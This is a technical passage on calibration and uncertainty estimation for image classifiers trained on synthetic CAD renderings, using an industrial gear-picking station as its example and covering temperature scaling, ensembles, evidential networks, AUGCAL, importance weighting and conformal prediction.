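Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) warn in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* that expected calibration error (ECE) is also unreliable with few images. Suppose a perfectly calibrated classifier gives about 80% confidence to each of 100 photographs. If a developer sorts them into ten bins of ten, chance alone will produce an ECE of nearly 10 percentage points on average. With 100 photographs, it is safer to use two or three bins, or to compare average confidence with accuracy.

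### How training raises confidence

The usual training loss, called cross-entropy or negative log-likelihood, is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gives to the correct label. In the earlier example, scores of 4, 2, 1 and 0 gave the first label a probability of 83%. If that label is correct, the loss is 0.19. Doubling or tripling all four scores doesn't change the predicted label, but doubling them raises its probability to 98% and cuts the loss to 0.02, and tripling them gives 99.7% and 0.003.

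If the second label is correct, doubling the scores raises the loss from 2.2 to 4.0, so mistakes on training images hold the scores down. When the training images are separable, meaning the network can classify them all correctly, training eventually eliminates these mistakes. Larger scores then always reduce the loss, so confidence keeps rising towards 100% for as long as training continues. Guo and colleagues give this as the reason large networks tend to be overconfident.

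"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" compared two networks on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 classes. Expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy, was 4.9 points for LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s, and 16.5 for a 110-layer ResNet. Calibration also got worse in wider networks and in those trained with less weight decay, a penalty on large weights. In one training run, the error rate on test photographs fell from 29% to 27% while the loss on the same photographs rose, so the network's probabilities got worse even as its labels became more accurate.

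Renderings are usually easier to classify than photographs, because they have no labelling errors and each machine part has a single CAD model. AlexNet, for example, made almost no mistakes on VisDA-17's held-out renderings. Randomisation makes the task harder, and some views may be ambiguous, but on clear views the network can still give one class a probability close to 1.

Guo and colleagues recommend temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by one number, *T*, before the softmax. With *T* = 2, the scores above give 58% confidence instead of 83%. The developer picks the *T* with the lowest loss on held-out labelled images. For a ResNet-152 on ImageNet, this reduced the ECE from 5.5 to 1.9 points. The method assumes that the held-out images come from the same distribution as the images the classifier will be used on, so a temperature chosen on renderings is right only for other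 renderings. It may even make confidence on photographs less accurate, because if the network classifies 99.9% of renderings correctly, fitting *T* to them pushes its confidence towards 99.9%.

### When accuracy falls faster than confidence

A simple identity shows why good calibration on renderings is not enough:

overconfidence on photographs = overconfidence on renderings + fall in accuracy − fall in average confidence,

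where overconfidence is average confidence minus accuracy. Suppose a classifier has 99% accuracy and 99% average confidence on renderings. On photographs its accuracy is 70% and its average confidence 90%. Its overconfidence is then 0 + 29 − 9 = 20 points. The ECE is at least this large, and may be larger if the classifier is underconfident in some bins. Calibrating on renderings can remove only the first term.

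When a classifier trained on renderings loses accuracy on photographs, its confidence must fall by the same amount for it to stay calibrated, but nothing in the training makes this happen. The loss never penalises high confidence on images outside the training set. A score is a weighted sum of features, and a photograph can produce larger feature values than any rendering did. For example, if a real gear has stronger highlights than the rendered ones, a network that uses highlights may give it a higher score. In a two-class problem, raising the score from 3 to 6 raises the confidence from 95% to 99.8%, whether or not the predicted label is right.

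A confidence threshold chosen on renderings fails for the same reason. If predictions above 90% confidence are right 99.9% of the time on renderings, a developer might accept all such predictions in the factory. In the example above, where confidence on photographs averages 90%, many of the accepted predictions would probably be wrong.

Ovadia and colleagues measured how calibration changes with the size of a shift. They trained networks on ordinary photographs and tested them on photographs distorted in 16 ways, such as blur and noise, at five strengths. The table gives the median and 75th-percentile ECE across the distorted test sets, in percentage points.

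| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, 75th percentile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling on undistorted images | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Average of ten networks | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

Temperature scaling helped, but much less than on undistorted images, where Guo and colleagues had used it to bring the ECE on CIFAR-10 below 1 point. All the methods became less reliable as the distortion increased. A method's calibration on undistorted test images poorly predicted its calibration on distorted ones.

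Improving accuracy on photographs doesn't necessarily make confidence scores more reliable. *AUGCAL* (Chattopadhyay, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found that better-adapted models could be more confident in their mistakes.

### Newer networks

Recent measurements are more encouraging for networks with extensive pre-training. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) compared three newer networks (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older ones (ResNet, ViT and Swin) on ImageNet and found that the newer networks were underconfident. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 9.4 points, while the ViT had an accuracy of 81.8% and an ECE of 3.8 points.

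This underconfidence helped under a shift. On ImageNet-V2, the later set of photographs, the ECE of the newer networks fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points, while that of the older networks rose by 1.6 to 5.1. Hekler and colleagues explain that a shift tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy, which partly cancels out the initial underconfidence. The newer networks also stayed fairly stable on ImageNet-A, a much harder set of photographs. The comparison with ResNet on that set is a little unfair, because its photographs were chosen from those that a ResNet-50 got wrong.

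Recalibrating on ordinary ImageNet photographs removed some of this protection. On the two strongest levels of distortion, temperature scaling made EVA's ECE 1.8 and 3.4 points worse than leaving its scores alone. This is probably because correcting underconfidence raises the scores, which worsens calibration when distortion lowers accuracy.

It is doubtful whether a factory classifier would benefit in the same way. When Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned networks on images of skin lesions, calibration again got worse as distortion reduced accuracy, even for ConvNeXt and BEiT. They conclude that the robustness on ImageNet came from pre-training on huge numbers of similar images, not from the network designs. Rendered gears are at least as specialised as skin lesions, so fine-tuning on them could have the same effect. ConvNeXt was still the best calibrated network on distorted skin images, so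 it remains a reasonable choice.

Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 networks on eight tasks with natural shifts, such as mammograms from a different scanner and wildlife photographs from new locations. Networks fine-tuned from large pre-trained models such as DINOv2 and CLIP were consistently better calibrated than those trained from random weights. Methods that improved calibration under the shift often made it worse on images like the training set. This trade-off should hardly matter for a classifier trained on renderings, because it will never have to label renderings once deployed.

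Calibration errors can still be very large when the test images look very different from the training images. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) gives an ECE of more than 55 points for uncorrected ImageNet networks on sketches of the same classes. If this is all overconfidence, the networks were wrong about more than half of the sketches. None of the networks in these studies learned its task from renderings, so the figures show how much a shift can affect confidence but do not predict the size of the effect for a particular set of synthetic images.

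### Whether a warning on each image is worth having

A classifier trained on synthetic images needs a warning of likely mistakes more than most do, because tests on synthetic images cannot establish its accuracy on real ones and labelled photographs are scarce. Once the classifier is in use, there are usually no labels. If the factory installs a new lamp and the gears start to shine differently, nobody may notice the errors until the wrong gear is found in a truck. A score calculated from each image might give an earlier warning, and the station could then pass doubtful parts to a person.

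A network learns its confidence from the same renderings as its labels, so both can fail together. Suppose a network is trained to tell two gears apart, and the second gear always has a bright highlight on one edge in the renderings, but in the factory the first gear has it instead. A network that relies on the highlight will mislabel the first gear, and the clearer the highlight, the more confident it will be. Training five more networks on the same renderings may not help, because they could all learn the same shortcut and agree on the wrong answer. Gaps in the synthetic images affect confidence as well as labels. Two networks could agree on every possible rendering, yet one could be 99% confident and the other 30% confident about a photograph that no rendering resembles.

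Confidence scores can still be useful without a guarantee that they are reliable. In Ovadia and colleagues' tests, averaging the predictions of ten networks kept calibration errors moderate under most distortions, although the training did not guarantee this. Some photographs probably fall between the classes the network has learned and get low confidence, while others resemble the wrong class and get high confidence. Measuring how common each kind is requires labelled photographs. It therefore seems sensible to use confidence to decide which parts a person should check first, but not as evidence that the other predictions are right.

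### An inspection line of 1,000 parts

Selective prediction accepts the classifier's label for a part when its confidence in that label passes a threshold, and otherwise sends the part to a person. Suppose 1,000 parts pass the camera in a day, the classifier labels about 800 of them correctly, and the threshold is 90%.

With calibrated scores, the classifier might give 95% confidence to 600 parts and 57.5% to the other 400. It labels 570 of the first group and 230 of the second correctly. The station accepts the 600, including 30 with the wrong label. The person checks the other 400 and, if they make no mistakes, corrects 170 labels.

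An overconfident classifier's scores can be too high but still in the right order. For example, it might give the same 600 parts 99% and the other 400 parts 92%, so the station accepts everything, including all 200 mistakes. The scores can also be both too high and partly in the wrong order. For example, the classifier might give 95% confidence to 900 parts and get 750 of them right, and give 60% to the remaining 100 and get 50 right.

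| Scores | Accepted | Mistakes implied by the scores | Actual mistakes accepted | Sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 600 | 30 | 30 | 400 |
| Too high, right order | 1,000 | 38 | 200 | 0 |
| Too high, partly wrong order | 900 | 45 | 150 | 100 |

The classifier's accuracy is 80% in every row, so measuring accuracy alone would not distinguish these cases. In the second row, raising the threshold to 95% would give the same result as calibrated scores, but the developer would need labelled photographs to find that out. In the third row, no threshold can do as well, and the only way to avoid the 150 mistakes is to send all the parts to a person.

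Checking a random sample of the accepted parts would quickly expose the problem. A person who checked 50 of the 900 would find about eight mistakes on average, rather than the two or three expected from the scores. These checks would also produce labelled photographs from the real camera.

### Familiar parts that look different and parts of no known class

A classifier may have low confidence for two reasons, which call for different responses. A first gear covered in oil may look unlike any rendering, but the classifier should still label it as a first gear. A newly introduced gear is not one of the known classes, so the classifier should reject it. Ovadia and colleagues test these cases separately. They want confidence to drop in line with accuracy when a known class looks different, and to be low when the class is new.

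A single confidence threshold may be unable to accept an oily gear while rejecting a gear of an unfamiliar type. If the classifier gives the oily gear 70% confidence and the unfamiliar one 85%, any threshold that rejects the unfamiliar gear also rejects the oily one. Classifiers are often highly confident about unfamiliar inputs. When Ovadia and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and tested them on letters from the notMNIST dataset, most methods gave many confident answers. They also trained classifiers on DNA from 10 classes of bacteria and tested them on a mixture that included 60 unfamiliar classes. Even with the best method, predictions made with at least 90% confidence were right less than 65% of the time.

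Out-of-distribution detection is meant to flag unfamiliar cases, but many detectors do this by measuring how much an input differs from the training images. When those images are synthetic, every photograph differs from them, so a detector set to accept 95% of renderings might reject every photograph, including clear pictures of the four known parts. A useful test therefore compares photographs of known classes with photographs of unknown ones.

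The standard score for such a test is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen image of a known class gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen image of an unknown one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

### Classifiers trained on generated images

In *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?*, Singh, Navaratnam and colleagues (2024) ran this test and several others on networks trained on images from text-to-image models. Two of these, Sariyildiz and colleagues' ResNet-50 and one of Fan and colleagues' vision transformers, were trained with class labels. SynCLR learned features from 600 million generated images without class labels, and SynCLIP, a version of CLIP, was trained on 371 million generated images and their captions. They compared these networks with nine trained on real images.

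The out-of-distribution detection test used ImageNet photographs as the known images and drew the unknown ones from two collections of scenes and one of plants and animals. The fifth column of the table shows how many unknown images pass a confidence threshold that accepts 95% of the known ones. The sixth gives average accuracy over ten kinds of image corruption, including motion blur, snow and JPEG compression. For the last column, the researchers altered each photograph adversarially, changing every pixel by at most 1/255 of the brightness range in the direction that increases the network's loss.

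| Network | Training images | ImageNet accuracy (%) | AUROC | Unknown images accepted (%) | Accuracy, corrupted images (%) | Accuracy, adversarial changes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Real | 80.1 | 0.86 | 60 | 53.0 | 27.0 |
| ResNet-50 | Generated | 42.9 | 0.70 | 86 | 14.4 | 2.1 |
| ViT-B | Real | 76.8 | 0.84 | 59 | 53.6 | 27.4 |
| ViT-B | Generated | 51.0 | 0.74 | 76 | 25.4 | 8.8 |
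| MoCo v3 | Real, no labels | 76.7 | 0.87 | 55 | 54.3 | 13.2 |
| DINOv2 | Real, no labels | 84.5 | 0.91 | 37 | 70.9 | 19.1 |
| SynCLR | Generated, no labels | 80.5 | 0.88 | 48 | 49.9 | 7.3 |
| CLIP | Real, with captions | 68.3 | 0.76 | 79 | 45.6 | 8.8 |
| SynCLIP | Generated, with captions | 55.1 | 0.72 | 76 | 23.5 | 2.4 |

The ResNet-50 trained on generated images did much worse than its counterpart on every measure. A threshold that kept 95% of the ImageNet photographs would also have kept 86% of the unknown images, making it almost useless as a filter. Part of the difference in AUROC probably comes from low accuracy, because a network that misclassifies most known photographs is likely to have low confidence in many of them.

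On corrupted images, the ResNet-50 trained on photographs kept 66% of its original accuracy, while the one trained on generated images kept only 34%. With motion blur, their accuracies were 47.6% and 5.6%. Singh and colleagues suggest that real photographs already contain such flaws and generated images do not. A rendering program can add blur, noise and compression, so a classifier trained on randomised renderings might lose less accuracy. The adversarial results matter less at a picking station, where nobody is likely to alter individual pixels to deceive the classifier.

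SynCLR came much closer to the networks trained on real images, and its AUROC of 0.88 was slightly better than MoCo v3's. But its training was not purely synthetic, because Singh and colleagues trained its final layer, and those of the other networks that had learned without labels, on ImageNet's labelled photographs. That layer turns features into confidence scores, so training it on real photographs may account for much of SynCLR's good performance.

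Singh and colleagues describe the networks trained on generated images as mostly well calibrated on ImageNet and, to some extent, on the paintings and cartoons of ImageNet-R. Calibration was worse on the difficult photographs of ImageNet-A, where networks trained on real images also did rather badly. SynCLIP, for example, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 16 points, against 14 for the same kind of network trained on the same number of real images. Training on a mixture of real and generated images, in equal or similar proportions, lowered the ECE to 11.

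It fits the vision transformer trained with class labels less well. Singh and colleagues report an ECE of 33 points for this network with a million images made from class names, and 28 with 16 million. Prompts based on captions of real photographs reduced it to 16 points with 16 million images, so more varied images seem to improve calibration as well as accuracy. This is still about three times the 5 to 6 points that Guo and colleagues measured for uncorrected ImageNet networks trained on photographs. Singh and colleagues also list calibration among the weaknesses of the networks trained on generated images with class labels.

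The comparison with real images is also not fully controlled. The baselines are ready-made networks from a public library, and their training recipes may differ from those of the synthetic-trained networks. The baseline ResNet-50 is 4 points more accurate than the published one that Sariyildiz and colleagues used for comparison, so a better recipe probably accounts for some of its lead. The recipe is unlikely to explain the 37-point difference in accuracy, but it could explain a good part of the smaller differences in AUROC and calibration. Training the same network with the same recipe on both kinds of image would show how much of each difference comes from the recipe.

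## Estimating uncertainty with few or no labelled photographs

When a classifier's raw confidence can't be trusted, a developer can improve on it in several ways, depending mostly on which photographs are available. There may be none before production starts. Once the camera is running, unlabelled photographs are easy to collect, and someone can usually label a hundred of them in an afternoon.

### Ensembles and dropout

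A deep ensemble is a group of networks that a developer trains on the same images from different random starting points. With *M* networks, the ensemble's probability for label *y* is the average

*p(y|x)* = (1/*M*) Σ *p*m*(y|x)*.

Suppose five networks give "first gear" probabilities of 95%, 90%, 85%, 30% and 20% for one photograph. The average is 64%, so the station would probably send the part to a person. With the first network alone, the station would have accepted the prediction.

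*Uncertainty Quantification with Deep Ensembles for 6D Object Pose Estimation* (Wursthorn, Hillemann and Ulrich, 2024) calls ensembles the state of the art for estimating uncertainty in deep learning. Ovadia and colleagues' tests on distorted photographs support this, but the networks in those tests were trained on photographs.

An ensemble helps only as far as its members make different mistakes. Let each network's error in a probability have variance σ², and let the errors of any two networks have correlation ρ. The variance of the average is then

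σ²( ρ + (1 − ρ)/*M* ).

If the networks' errors are independent, averaging five networks cuts the variance to a fifth. If the correlation ρ between their errors is 0.8, averaging five networks still leaves 84% of the variance, and averaging a thousand leaves 80%. Averaging does not reduce an error that every network makes in the same direction, such as confusing the two gears because of a misleading highlight.

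This is a serious worry for synthetic training. *Fast Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Object Pose Estimation* (2020) notes that networks trained on synthetic images to estimate an object's position and orientation are often wrong but overconfident on real images. A partial remedy is to train each ensemble member on a differently made set of renderings, for example with another renderer or another range of materials. Disagreement between members would then reveal predictions that depend on a rendering choice, but it would not reveal a flaw common to all the sets, such as the lack of any example with a chipped tooth.

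Training five large networks takes a lot of compute. *Classifier Ensemble for Efficient Uncertainty Calibration of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a version that needs less, in which five final classifiers with different random starting weights share one backbone, the part of the network that computes the features. This seems a poor choice for models trained on renderings, because a misleading feature in the backbone reaches all five classifiers.

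Monte Carlo dropout, which Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016, gets varied predictions from a single network. Dropout sets a random selection of the network's internal values to zero at each training step. Most networks switch it off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout keeps it on, passes the same photograph through the network *T* times and averages the results:

*p(y|x)* ≈ (1/*T*) Σ *f*y(*x*; *w*, *m*t),

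where *m*t is the random pattern of zeros in pass *t*. As Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, point out, an ensemble needs several training runs, while dropout needs several passes for every image and a network with dropout layers. Dropout probably detects shared mistakes less well than an ensemble does, because all its predictions come from one set of weights.

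### Evidential networks

An evidential network tries to express "I don't know" in a single pass. Karimi and Samavi (2024), in *Evidential Uncertainty Sets in Deep Classifiers Using Conformal Prediction*, describe the steps. The network replaces the softmax with a function that cannot be negative, such as one that turns negative scores into zero. The result for each label *k* is its evidence *e*k. Adding 1 gives αk = *e*k + 1, the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over sets of class probabilities. With *K* labels and α₀ as the sum of all the αk, the probability of label *k* and the uncertainty are

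*p*k = αk / α₀ and *u* = *K* / α₀.

| Evidence for the four parts | α₀ | Probabilities | Uncertainty *u* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16, 0, 0, 0 | 20 | 85%, 5%, 5%, 5% | 0.2 |
| 8, 8, 0, 0 | 20 | 45%, 45%, 5%, 5% | 0.2 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 4 | 25% each | 1 |

The first two rows have the same uncertainty, although in the second the network cannot tell two parts apart. *Flexible Visual Recognition by Evidential Modeling of Confusion and Ignorance* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes such cases by measuring confusion between known classes separately from ignorance of the input. The network gives each class its own plausibility between 0 and 1. Ignorance is the product of (1 − plausibility) over all classes. Belief in a class is its plausibility multiplied by the (1 − plausibility) terms of all the other classes. Confusion is 1 minus the ignorance and the sum of the beliefs.

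With only two gears, plausibilities of 0.9 and 0.9 give an ignorance of 0.01 and a confusion of 0.81, and plausibilities of 0.1 and 0.1 give the reverse. A softmax could give each gear 50% in both cases. The two cases need different responses at a picking station. A worker could turn an ambiguous gear to face the camera, but that would not help with a part that isn't in the catalogue.

Training does not ensure sensible values for photographs. The usual evidential loss is ln α₀ − ln αy for the correct label *y*, which equals −ln *p*y, the ordinary cross-entropy. Raising the evidence for a correctly labelled rendering from 16 to 96 cuts the loss from 0.16 to 0.03 and the uncertainty from 0.2 to 0.04. A second term penalises evidence for wrong labels, but both terms apply only to the training images. Fan, Liu and colleagues found the intended pattern on a toy problem with three clusters of points,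 with high confusion along the boundaries between clusters. On photographs, the network could still produce strong evidence for the wrong label or assign high ignorance to every image.

### A temperature fitted on renderings

Temperature scaling needs no photographs if the developer fits the temperature on held-out renderings, but in the AUGCAL paper, Chattopadhyay and colleagues report that this increased both overconfidence and calibration error on photographs in a VisDA-17 test. They trained vision transformers on 80% of the renderings, together with unlabelled photographs, and used the other 20% to fit the temperature.

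For one network already trained to be better calibrated, temperature scaling raised the expected calibration error (ECE) on photographs from 7.2 to 8.0 points and the average confidence in its mistakes from 88% to 93%. Fitting the temperature on renderings altered with PASTA instead gave almost the same result, probably because the network classified even the altered renderings so well that higher confidence on them was justified.

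### Checking a prediction against the CAD model

A manufacturer has one source of information that most classification projects lack, the exact shape of every part. A render-and-compare check uses it after the classifier has made its prediction:

1. The classifier or detector proposes a part, such as the first gear, and a region of the photograph.
2. A pose estimator works out where the part is and how it is turned, which takes three coordinates and three angles.
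3. A renderer draws the CAD model in that pose, as the real camera would see it.
4. The program compares the drawn outline with the outline in the photograph and, if the camera measures depth, the two sets of depths.
5. If they agree poorly, the station sends the part to a person.

A common measure of agreement is intersection over union (IoU), the area both outlines cover divided by the area at least one covers. It is 1 for a perfect match.

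Tao and Choi tested such a check on T-LESS, a dataset of 30 industrial objects with little surface texture. They first drew each object in its true pose to find the best the check could do. The average IoU with the visible part of the object was 0.86 rather than 1, probably because other objects partly hid many of them. An ideal version of the check separated correct from incorrect proposals almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.996.

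The practical version used a detector's proposals and poses estimated by the MegaPose network. Over 689 proposals in 100 photographs, the average IoU with the whole object was 0.73. Combining depth agreement with the detector's confidence distinguished good poses from bad ones with an AUROC of 0.88. This is useful but far from the ideal, and depth agreement could not replace the detector's confidence. The detector had also trained on 50 labelled photographs, so the result does not show how the full pipeline would perform without any labelled photographs.

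Tao and Choi list the conditions under which the check fails, including shiny or transparent surfaces, symmetrical objects, clutter, and production lines too fast for the extra computation. The check also cannot recover objects the detector missed, which were about 18% of the objects in their test.

For the picking station, the check's usefulness depends mainly on how much the shapes differ. A pinion labelled as a coupling half should fail clearly, and so should a new part that resembles none of the four CAD models. Two gears that differ by a few teeth have nearly the same outline, so a small error in the estimated pose could affect the comparison more than the difference in teeth does. Comparing the edges of the teeth might work better than comparing whole outlines. Still, the check can catch a mistake that every member of an ensemble makes, because it tests something the classifier may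 have ignored.

### AUGCAL: calibrating on altered renderings

With unlabelled photographs, a developer can combine domain adaptation with training for calibration. AUGCAL makes two changes to an existing adaptation method. It replaces each rendering with a strongly altered version, made with PASTA or RandAugment, and it adds a loss that penalises the difference between accuracy and average confidence on these altered renderings:

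*L*CAL = | share of labels correct − average confidence |.

If a network labels 28 of 32 altered renderings correctly with an average confidence of 97%, this loss is |0.875 − 0.97|, or about 0.095. The total loss is

*L*task + λUDA *L*UDA + λCAL *L*CAL,

where *L*UDA is the loss of the adaptation method, the only part that uses photographs. The two changes depend on each other. On clean renderings, a network soon gets nearly every label right with nearly 100% confidence, so the calibration loss is close to zero and teaches it nothing. Altered renderings are harder, so the network makes mistakes for the loss to act on.

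The loss compares only averages, so a network that is 20 points overconfident on half the images and 20 points underconfident on the other half has a loss of zero.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested AUGCAL on VisDA-17 with an adaptation method that combines SDAT and MIC. SDAT trains the network to produce features from which a second classifier cannot tell renderings from photographs. MIC trains the network to give a photograph with hidden patches the same label as the complete photograph. All the networks started from ImageNet weights. The table shows results on the COCO photographs, with PASTA as the alteration. The last column, the prediction rejection ratio, measures how well confidence identifies mistakes, with 0 for a random ranking and 100 for a perfect one.

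| Network | Training | Accuracy (%) | ECE (points) | Average confidence in mistakes (%) | Rejection ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | SDAT and MIC | 92.5 | 7.7 | 89.1 | 63.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | The same with AUGCAL | 92.9 | 6.8 | 85.7 | 67.8 |
| ResNet-101 | SDAT and MIC | 81.0 | 14.3 | 82.8 | 46.9 |
| ResNet-101 | The same with AUGCAL | 84.3 | 11.9 | 81.1 | 53.3 |

Every measure improved for both networks, but only modestly. The ECE fell by 0.8 points for the transformer and 2.4 for the ResNet, both less than twice the standard error of the difference. The ResNet baseline was also weak. MIC's developers had reported 86.9% accuracy for it, more than the rerun reached even with AUGCAL.

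The two changes worked better together than separately. For the transformer, the rejection ratio was 65.7 with altered renderings alone, 66.6 with the calibration loss alone and 67.8 with both. On a separate task, labelling every pixel of a street scene, accuracy was stable when the weight λCAL was around 1 but fell when it was 5 or more. At 100, the score dropped from about 70% to 28%.

The most important figure for the picking station is how confident the model is when it is wrong. Even with AUGCAL, the transformer's wrong answers had an average confidence of 86%, so a threshold of 80% would let many of them through.

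### What the bound behind AUGCAL guarantees

Chattopadhyay and colleagues support the method with a bound on the calibration loss for photographs. They assume covariate shift. Let *w(x)* = *q(x)*/*p(x)* be the density ratio, and let *L* be the calibration loss. If the renderings cover the photographs, the expected loss on photographs equals a weighted average over renderings:

E_T[*L*] = E_S[*wL*].

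Two standard inequalities then give

E_S[*wL*] ≤ √( E_S[*w*²] × E_S[*L*²] ) ≤ ½ E_S[*w*²] + ½ E_S[*L*²].

The first term on the right is half of a divergence between photographs and renderings (a different measure from the *d* in Ben-David and colleagues' bound). The second is half the average squared loss on renderings. AUGCAL is designed to reduce the first term by making renderings more like photographs, and the second through the added loss.

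The final form of the bound can never fall below one half. The average of *w* over the renderings is always 1, and the average of a square is at least the square of the average, so E_S[*w*²] is at least 1. Even if renderings and photographs had exactly the same distribution and the loss on renderings were zero, the bound would allow a gap of 50 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. Once E_S[*w*²] reaches 2, the bound reaches 1 and is no longer informative, because the gap can never exceed 1.

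Most of the looseness in the bound comes from the last inequality, which replaces a product with a sum. If there is no shift and the loss on every rendering is 0.02, the middle expression gives 0.02 and the final one gives 0.5002. If E_S[*w*²] is 100 and the loss is the same, they give 0.2 and about 50.

If some photographs never occur as renderings, the divergence is infinite, and so is the bound. The first equation also fails, because the middle expression is an average over renderings and so leaves those photographs out. Odunlami and colleagues' results suggest that such gaps, or density ratios so large that the effect is practically the same, are common with synthetic images.

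There are two further gaps between the theory and the method. The derivation assumes a separate loss for each image, whereas AUGCAL's loss compares averages over a batch. And to show that altered renderings are closer to photographs, Chattopadhyay and colleagues measured a distance between features instead of the divergence in the bound. On VisDA-17, this distance fell from 4.8 to 4.2 with PASTA and to 3.5 with RandAugment. They note that it is informative about the divergence only if the density ratio is bounded, which nobody can check. The bound gives a reason to try the two changes but guarantees very little, so the case for AUGCAL rests on its measured results.

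### Reweighting the renderings

Importance weighting uses the same density ratio to estimate how a classifier would do on photographs. The developer trains a second classifier to distinguish unlabelled photographs from renderings. If it gives image *x* a probability *c(x)* of being a photograph, and it trained on equal numbers of both, the estimated weight is

*w(x)* = *c(x)* / (1 − *c(x)*).

A rendering with a *c* of 0.5 has a weight of 1, and one with a *c* of 0.9 has a weight of 9. The weighted average loss over held-out renderings estimates the average loss on photographs. The same weights can be used to fit a temperature.

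The estimate can be unreliable because synthetic images are usually easy to recognise as synthetic. Suppose 9,999 of 10,000 renderings have a *c* of about 0.01, and one unusually convincing rendering has a *c* of 0.99. Its weight is 99, almost as much as all the others combined. A standard formula for the effective number of images, (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*², gives about 4. The estimate is therefore about as reliable as an average over four images, and a different random set of renderings could change it completely.

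The evidence from VisDA is consistent with this. *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) used importance-weighted validation to choose a setting for an adaptation method from 2018. This worked poorly, which the paper attributes to unstable weights caused by a large gap between the two domains in the pre-trained features. Using a weaker classifier or limiting the largest weights makes the estimate more stable but also moves it back towards the accuracy on renderings.

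### Estimating accuracy without labels

Sometimes a developer mainly needs to know whether accuracy in the factory is nearer 95% or 70%. The simplest estimate of accuracy without labels is the classifier's average confidence on the new photographs, which is too high whenever the classifier is overconfident on them.

In 2022, Garg and colleagues proposed an improvement called average thresholded confidence (ATC). It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of held-out source images above it equals the classifier's accuracy on those images. The estimated accuracy on the target photographs is the share of them above the same threshold. For example, if the classifier is 99% accurate on held-out renderings and 99% of those renderings have a confidence above 62%, the threshold is 62%. If 88% of the factory photographs exceed that threshold, the estimated accuracy is 88%.

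*ALSA* (2025) compared several such estimates for classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. On two newer collections of similar photographs and a set of artificially corrupted ones, ATC was off by 1.3 to 4.6 points on average, and average confidence by 4.8 to 8.0. None of the image datasets the paper lists pairs renderings with photographs.

ATC is particularly weak with renderings because its threshold can depend on very few of them. If a classifier gets 99.9% of SIP-17's 1,200 held-out renderings of the four parts right, the threshold is set by the one or two with the lowest confidence. A single strange rendering could move the threshold from 50% to 80% and change the estimate. Harder held-out renderings would base the threshold on more images, but the developer would have to guess how hard to make them.

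Baek and colleagues, also in 2022, used agreement between networks instead. They found that where accuracy on familiar images predicts accuracy on unfamiliar ones along a straight line, the rate at which pairs of networks agree often follows the same line. Agreement needs no labels, so a developer can measure it on renderings and photographs for several pairs of networks and fit

Φ⁻¹(agreement on photographs) = *a* Φ⁻¹(agreement on renderings) + *b*,

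where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which spreads out rates close to 100%. Putting a network's accuracy on renderings into the same equation gives its estimated accuracy on photographs. With an *a* of 0.8 and a *b* of −1, for instance, 99% on renderings becomes about 81% on photographs.

This looks promising because the errors of Odunlami and colleagues' 90 networks on generated images were strongly correlated with their errors on photographs. But the experiment did not measure agreement between networks, so it does not show that agreement follows the same line. If the networks share a shortcut, they will agree on wrong labels, and the accuracy estimate will be too high. If they all score close to 100% on renderings, there is also very little variation to fit a line to.

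Both methods estimate one number for a whole set of photographs, so they cannot show which parts a person should check. They could still be useful as an alarm. If the estimate falls sharply after the factory installs a new lamp, for example, someone should label some new photographs.

### A temperature fitted on photographs

A small set of labelled photographs makes temperature scaling much more dependable, because the images used for fitting then resemble the ones the classifier will label. With scores *z*i and correct labels *y*i for *n* photographs, the developer chooses the *T* that minimises

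−(1/*n*) Σ ln softmax(*z*i/*T*) at *y*i.

Since *T* is a single number, a hundred photographs are enough to correct severe overconfidence, though not to calibrate precisely. Suppose a two-class classifier has a score of 3, or 95% confidence, on each of 100 photographs and labels 80 correctly. The best temperature is 2.2, which lowers the confidence to 80%. But with 100 photographs the margin of error on the accuracy is about 8 points, so the right temperature could plausibly be between 1.5 and 3.2.

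A single temperature cannot correct confidence scores that are in the wrong order, such as when the classifier is more confident about oily gears it misclassifies than about clean gears it classifies correctly. The developer should also measure the result on photographs that were not used to choose *T*.

### Conformal prediction on photographs

Split conformal prediction replaces the single label with a set of labels, and it guarantees how often the set contains the right one. Ries and colleagues set out the general procedure. Applied to the picking station with 99 labelled photographs and a 10% error target, it works like this:

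1. Train the classifier without using the 99 photographs.
2. Give each photograph a score that is high when the classifier does badly. A simple choice is 1 minus the probability of the correct label.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take number ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where α is the error target and the brackets mean rounding up. Here that is 100 × 0.9, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score.
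4. For a new photograph, include every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

If the 90th smallest score is 0.85, the set contains every label whose probability is at least 15%. Probabilities of 83%, 11%, 4% and 2% give a set with only the first gear. Probabilities of 50%, 40%, 8% and 2% give a set with both gears, and the station can prompt a person to choose between them.

The guarantee requires only that the 99 photographs and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. Ignoring ties, the new photograph's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the correct label. This holds even if the classifier is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, although a bad classifier produces large sets.

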